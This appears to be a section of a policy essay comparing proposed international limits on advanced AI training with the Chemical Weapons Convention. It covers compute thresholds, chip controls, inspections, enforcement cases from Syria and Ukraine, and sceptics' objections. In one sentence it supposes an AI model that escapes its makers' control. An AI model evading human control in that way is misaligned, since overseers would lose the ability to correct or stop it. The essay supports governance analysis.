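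- leave smaller runs alone
- allow clusters of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, only at declared and monitored sites.

Members would have 120 days to find such clusters and move them to those sites. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

Much of this has a precedent in the CWC, including declared facilities, a ban on transfers to outsiders and national laws to bind private companies. The draft also adapts the general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical is presumed to be a weapon unless its owner has a legitimate purpose for it. Anyone who breaks the draft's training limits without permission is likewise presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. But purpose is a poor guide to danger in AI. Someone who fills a shell with sarin knows they are making a weapon, while a company could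 train a catastrophic model and sincerely intend to sell a helpful one, which is why the draft has to rely so heavily on numerical limits.

The draft also borrows the challenge inspection but reverses the voting rule. An inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which no CWC member can do. This removes the feature that makes the CWC's version powerful on paper, though both countries might not join without a veto, and Scher and colleagues expect each to keep watching the other with its own intelligence services.

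### Three training runs under the draft

Suppose a university, a start-up and a large company each want to train a model. The university needs 10^21 FLOP, the start-up needs 5×10^22, and the company needs 4×10^24, about as much as it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

| Training run | Under the draft | Nearest match in the CWC |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | No report, no approval | A plant too small to declare |
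| 5×10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval on site by American and Chinese inspectors, listed methods only | Schedule 2 |
| 4×10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the new authority grants an exemption, for example for medical technology | Schedule 1 |

The start-up would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors access to its data before it began training. That is stricter than Schedule 2, under which companies declare what they make but do not need the OPCW's permission to make it.

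The limit on chips backs up the limit on training, but more effectively at some levels than others. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would finish the university's run in about 17 hours, the start-up's in 37 days and the company's in eight years. The company's banned run would therefore be impractical on unmonitored chips, but the start-up could skip the approval process and train its model in a building that inspectors had no reason to visit.

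The match with the schedules fails over time. A limit in kilograms keeps its meaning because sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1997, but a limit in FLOP loosens as researchers find ways to get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model as capable as the company's would need 4×10^24 ÷ 3^t FLOP after t years. It would fall below the ban's limit after about 15 months, and after five and a half years nobody would have to report it. To keep banning the same capability, the authority would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3×10^23 after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two.

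This is why the draft restricts research as well as computation. It also lets the head of the new authority change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests that show when a model has matched earlier performance with less computation. CWC members have never had to move that fast. They first changed the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, following a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. They could wait because the general purpose criterion already covered the new agents.

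### What happens when a member cheats

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 but continued its chemical attacks. Inspectors found inconsistencies in its declarations, and from 2014 they reported problems that grew into a list of 26 unresolved issues. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. The inspections worked better than the enforcement, and little changed until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

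Syria's new government has let the inspectors back in, but by March 2026 they had settled only seven of the 26 issues and visited 20 of the more than 100 places that may have been involved. In January 2026 they went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders and learned that someone had taken them away a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard for destruction. The OPCW's investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had carried out a 2016 attack on the town of Kafr Zeita.

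Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that Syria got its voting rights back in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that this puts such work at risk.

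The OPCW has established less in Ukraine, where Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of chemical attacks. OPCW experts visited three times at Ukraine's request and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. They did not determine who had used it. But the United States concluded by 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons, and in July 2025 Dutch military intelligence reported that they were also using chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces. Russian drones drop gas grenades to drive soldiers out of their trenches, according to the report, reprinted from the Kyiv Independent in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025).

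The OPCW cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, and its standing mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria. Russia has faced some political consequences. It failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, while Ukraine won one, according to Particle News' *Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia Win OPCW Council Seats as Russia Loses Bid Again*.

An AI agreement with enforcement like this would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who think a single breach could lead to human extinction. Their draft therefore allows members to sabotage or bomb a violator's AI facilities as a last resort, after steps such as sanctions. That threat might frighten a small country into compliance, but the United States and China seem unlikely to carry it out against each other, since both have nuclear weapons.

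### AI in the OPCW's own work

The OPCW has begun to consider what AI means for the CWC itself. A group of 15 experts spent 2025 on the question and published its findings in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As of March the report still needed formal adoption by the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. The experts found that AI is already changing chemical research, and that the same tools could reduce the skill and time needed to design a toxic chemical. Automated laboratories that people can operate remotely may also change the signs inspectors use to recognise weapons work.

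They also saw uses for AI in inspection. It could make decades of declarations searchable, flag inconsistencies for a person to check, and help inspectors prepare for visits and train for dangerous ones. The group made 16 recommendations, among them that the OPCW hire AI specialists, draw up a list of warning signs of misuse, and keep track of companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, with special attention to tools the public can use without checks. For the companies themselves, the experts suggest only raising awareness and encouraging better governance. The CWC requires chemical plants to declare what they make but puts no such duty on companies that sell the software.

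## The case that AI is too useful and too general for these models

Sceptics of an AI ban point out that chemical companies could accept a ban on nerve agents because they made their money from other products. They think states gave up chemical weapons because they could do without them, and that nobody can do without AI.

### When states give up a weapon

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make the most careful version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, though they still think some AI arms control is possible. They studied attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present and asked why some had worked. They distinguish between whether states want a limit and whether they could keep to it.

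States' willingness to limit a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Their ability to maintain the limit depends on how clear it is, whether armies can comply with it in practice, whether others can detect a breach, and how many states have to agree.

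States will ban a horrible weapon if they have other weapons that serve the same purpose. Almost every state has renounced gas, yet nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to military value, because no other weapon can match the political effects of nuclear weapons.

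Limited usefulness explains why states agreed to the CWC better than it explains why the United States did not use gas in the Second World War, even where one of its generals thought gas was the most promising weapon available. Usefulness is also a better explanation of which weapons states keep than of which ones they use. No weapon is more valuable than the nuclear bomb, yet no state has used one in war since 1945. Governments might therefore accept rules on how they use a powerful AI system long before they agree not to have one.

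A ban on military AI would also be unclear. Any soldier can understand "no gas", but people disagree about what counts as AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Those states did try to limit particular industrial products, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and Lamberth and Scharre think governments could limit particular uses of AI. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, because an observer can see a drone's size but not its software. They could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, or restrict large collections of AI chips. A limit on AI in nuclear command systems would be much harder, because rivals could not see whether anyone was complying.

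### Chemistry is general-purpose too

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that AI has uses across the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold, but AI has no ingredient as easy to control. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, so a treaty has no single moment of acquisition to prevent. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an unproven concept.

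Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, while AI is essentially software. Both pairs of writers would rather model AI governance on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies may sell them.

These objections are stronger against the nuclear model than against the CWC. Like AI, chemistry has uses across the economy, no one can monopolize chlorine, and the CWC does not try to stop chemistry from spreading. Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear analogy overlook some of its uses, since many writers turn to nuclear history for concepts, bold ideas or warnings about what will fail. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not suggest that a nuclear-style treaty would work.

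In the 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe asked when the overlap between civilian and military uses prevents an agreement. They scored 24 weapons technologies, some over several periods, on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and when a technology is widely used, close inspection reveals other secrets. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where an inspection good enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments can accept.

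| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Use in armed forces / economy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Easy to tell apart | Narrow / narrow | Agreements with various kinds of verification |
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Hard to tell apart | Narrow / narrow | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Hard to tell apart | Narrow / wide | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
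| Biological, 1953–2020 | Hard to tell apart | Narrow / wide | Agreement without verification |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | Hard to tell apart | Wide / wide | No agreement |

Chemical and biological technology have the same scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biological technology in the dead zone, and only the chemical treaty has inspectors. One possible reason for the difference is industry's attitude. Chemical companies helped shape the CWC's rules, while the United States rejected biological inspections partly to protect commercial secrets. If that is right, the prospects for AI inspections depend on what AI companies will accept as well as on the technology.

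AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe excluded those that, like electricity, only improve other weapons. They later placed AI in the dead zone in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that inspectors would probably need to see a large model's algorithms and training data to verify limits on it, and no government or company would want to show those to a rival.

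Technologies can leave the dead zone, or at least become easier to inspect, if governments deploy them differently. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets were still on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

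Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware. This might help with drones, but it would not help with a civilian model that teaches someone to make a plague, or one that escapes its makers' control, because such models would be dangerous without any military role.

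### Profit and prestige

The leading AI companies take in billions of dollars a quarter from products that hundreds of millions of people use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that competition between AI developers is a trap. A developer that races may capture the market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back falls behind if its rivals race. Racing is therefore the better choice for each developer whatever its rivals do, although every developer would be better off if all of them held back.

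Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in eight respects and rates AI the hardest to govern in every one. For example, armies could use conventional weapons instead of gas, but AI has no substitute. Leading in AI also brings prestige, unlike using gas, which brings disgrace.

However, racing is the better choice only if its benefits outweigh any penalties and disgrace, and a taboo is meant to make that less likely. Dasdan's evidence mostly comes from situations without strong rules. OpenAI began as a non-profit and restructured twice to raise more money, and a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development did not produce one. Both armies in Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, but no treaty banned those drones. These cases show how strong the pressure to compete is, but not whether it would overcome an established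 taboo. What brings prestige can also change, as when Ukraine gained standing by giving up nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the chemical model reply that the CWC bans chemicals only when they are meant for weapons and leaves the rest of the industry alone. Horowitz and Kahn give this reply some support, because they expect most uses of AI to be commercial or, in armed forces, to involve tasks such as decision support rather than weapons. A ban on using AI to make nerve agents would leave nearly all of these uses unaffected, but a ban on superintelligence would interfere with the industry because some companies are trying to build it.

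How much states would give up under a ban on the most capable AI systems depends on how much more those systems are worth than the ones just below them. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models which trail the leaders may be good enough for most business and core military work. They mean this as a reason to doubt controls on the most advanced AI, since states could get most of what they want without it. But if they are right, states would also find a ban easier to accept.

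Prices offer one way to find out. If customers keep paying much more for the newest models than for year-old ones, the sceptics are probably right about how much people would give up under a limit. If the difference shrinks, a limit becomes easier to accept. A change in prestige would show in how people talk about their work. Companies that now advertise their progress towards superintelligence might start to deny it, as both sides in Syria denied using gas.

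### Where the line falls

A gas attack is a visible event with victims, whereas most proposals for governing advanced AI would forbid a stage in a gradual process, such as a training run somewhat larger than the last one.

Lamberth and Scharre found that armies have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Rules that armies can break by accident are especially fragile. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. An AI developer could also accidentally cross a line by misjudging a new model.

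Early rules can also fail to cover the methods that states later use. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas applied only to projectiles, so Germany did not technically break it when it released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres.

Still, states have successfully banned some weapons in advance, including nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. They also banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The laser rule doesn't specify a beam power, so it does not go out of date as lasers improve, and it has held so far. Like the CWC's general purpose criterion, it depends on intention, so it would suit a ban on autonomous weapons better than a ban on general models.

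A numerical limit avoids the question of intention. The Cold War missile treaties had complicated numerical rules, which Lamberth and Scharre think were workable because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. A compute threshold could work similarly, but it would be a legal limit rather than a taboo, because people are unlikely to feel revulsion at 10^24 arithmetic operations. They would more likely stigmatize something they could picture, such as a massacre by autonomous drones.

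Governments could test a proposed line before writing it into a treaty by giving teams from rival countries the same set of AI models and asking which ones had crossed it. If the teams mostly agreed, the line would be clear enough to negotiate over. If each team cleared its own country's models, a treaty would need a different line.

### Counting chips

The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI inspectors have no comparable instrument, because methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Lamberth and Scharre write that a government could pass an inspection and update its software after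 the inspectors left.

Chips are easier to check. Companies train leading models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks, and Lamberth and Scharre think controls on chips could work even if some chips evaded them, because a cheater would need so many. Baker, whom Hatz cites, studied nuclear verification and concluded that checks on AI might be manageable if they focused on hardware. Controlling chips is much less effective once a model has been trained, because using it generally takes far less computing power than training it. People can also copy a trained model, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the message board 4chan.

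The sceptics gained some evidence on 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified to the US Senate Banking Committee. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies may use computing power remotely, without any chips crossing the border.

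Huang's admission is good evidence that chips get past the controls, because he had commercial reasons not to make it. It does not show how many get through, and it concerns American export controls, which China has no obligation to help enforce. Under a treaty, China would promise to declare its chips and let inspectors count them. It might still cheat, but smugglers would have to hide the chips from inspectors in China as well as from American customs officers.

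How much smuggling a treaty could tolerate depends on the limits it sets. At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would need about 500 H100 chips to finish in three months, or just over 60 servers with eight chips each. A fairly small smuggling operation could supply that. A run 100 times larger would need about 50,000 chips, and a building and power supply that would be much harder to hide.

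Smuggling is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty with low limits than for one that covers only the largest training runs. The problem would get worse as a treaty lowered its limits to keep up with more efficient training.

A trial registry in a few willing countries could show the share of chips that inspectors cannot find. The case for inspections would be much stronger if inspectors found nearly all the chips, and much weaker if someone trained a leading model on chips that no inspector knew about.

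### What the great powers want

Inspections also require governments that want them. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that an agreement on AI requires the parties to share a sense of threat, agree that they need to address it, and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a shared sense of the nuclear threat, because they remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear one. Lewis thinks China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development, and he finds Russia's thinking unclear.

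Lewis also warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could allow the same tactic, because it favours whichever country can train capable models with less computation.

The nuclear record partly supports Lewis. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China may not agree on much until both feel vulnerable. Afina and Lewis noted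 in 2023 that Hiroshima had already shown what nuclear weapons could do, but they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

Supporters of norms reply that the nuclear taboo grew despite American opposition. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can happen until the great powers agree, but a weaker one to Lewis, who is writing about formal agreements. The public can come to despise a weapon without government permission, but inspectors need that permission to enter an American or Chinese data centre. The Soviet Union also supported the nuclear taboo, which it stood to gain from. It is not clear which great power would gain from a stigma on advanced AI, and in November 2026 Russia and the United States resisted binding rules even on autonomous weapons.

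In wartime, a norm would also have to survive violations by the enemy. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led the other to respond in kind.

Lewis's argument would look weaker if the United States and China both accepted a limit that disadvantaged their own leading developers. Dasdan's test is stricter and requires a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months that includes the major developers. Supporters of norms would need to find a government that wanted a system, believed it would work, and held back because of how others would react. Tannenwald found this kind of evidence in the records of Eisenhower's private meetings, but the equivalent records for AI may stay secret for decades.
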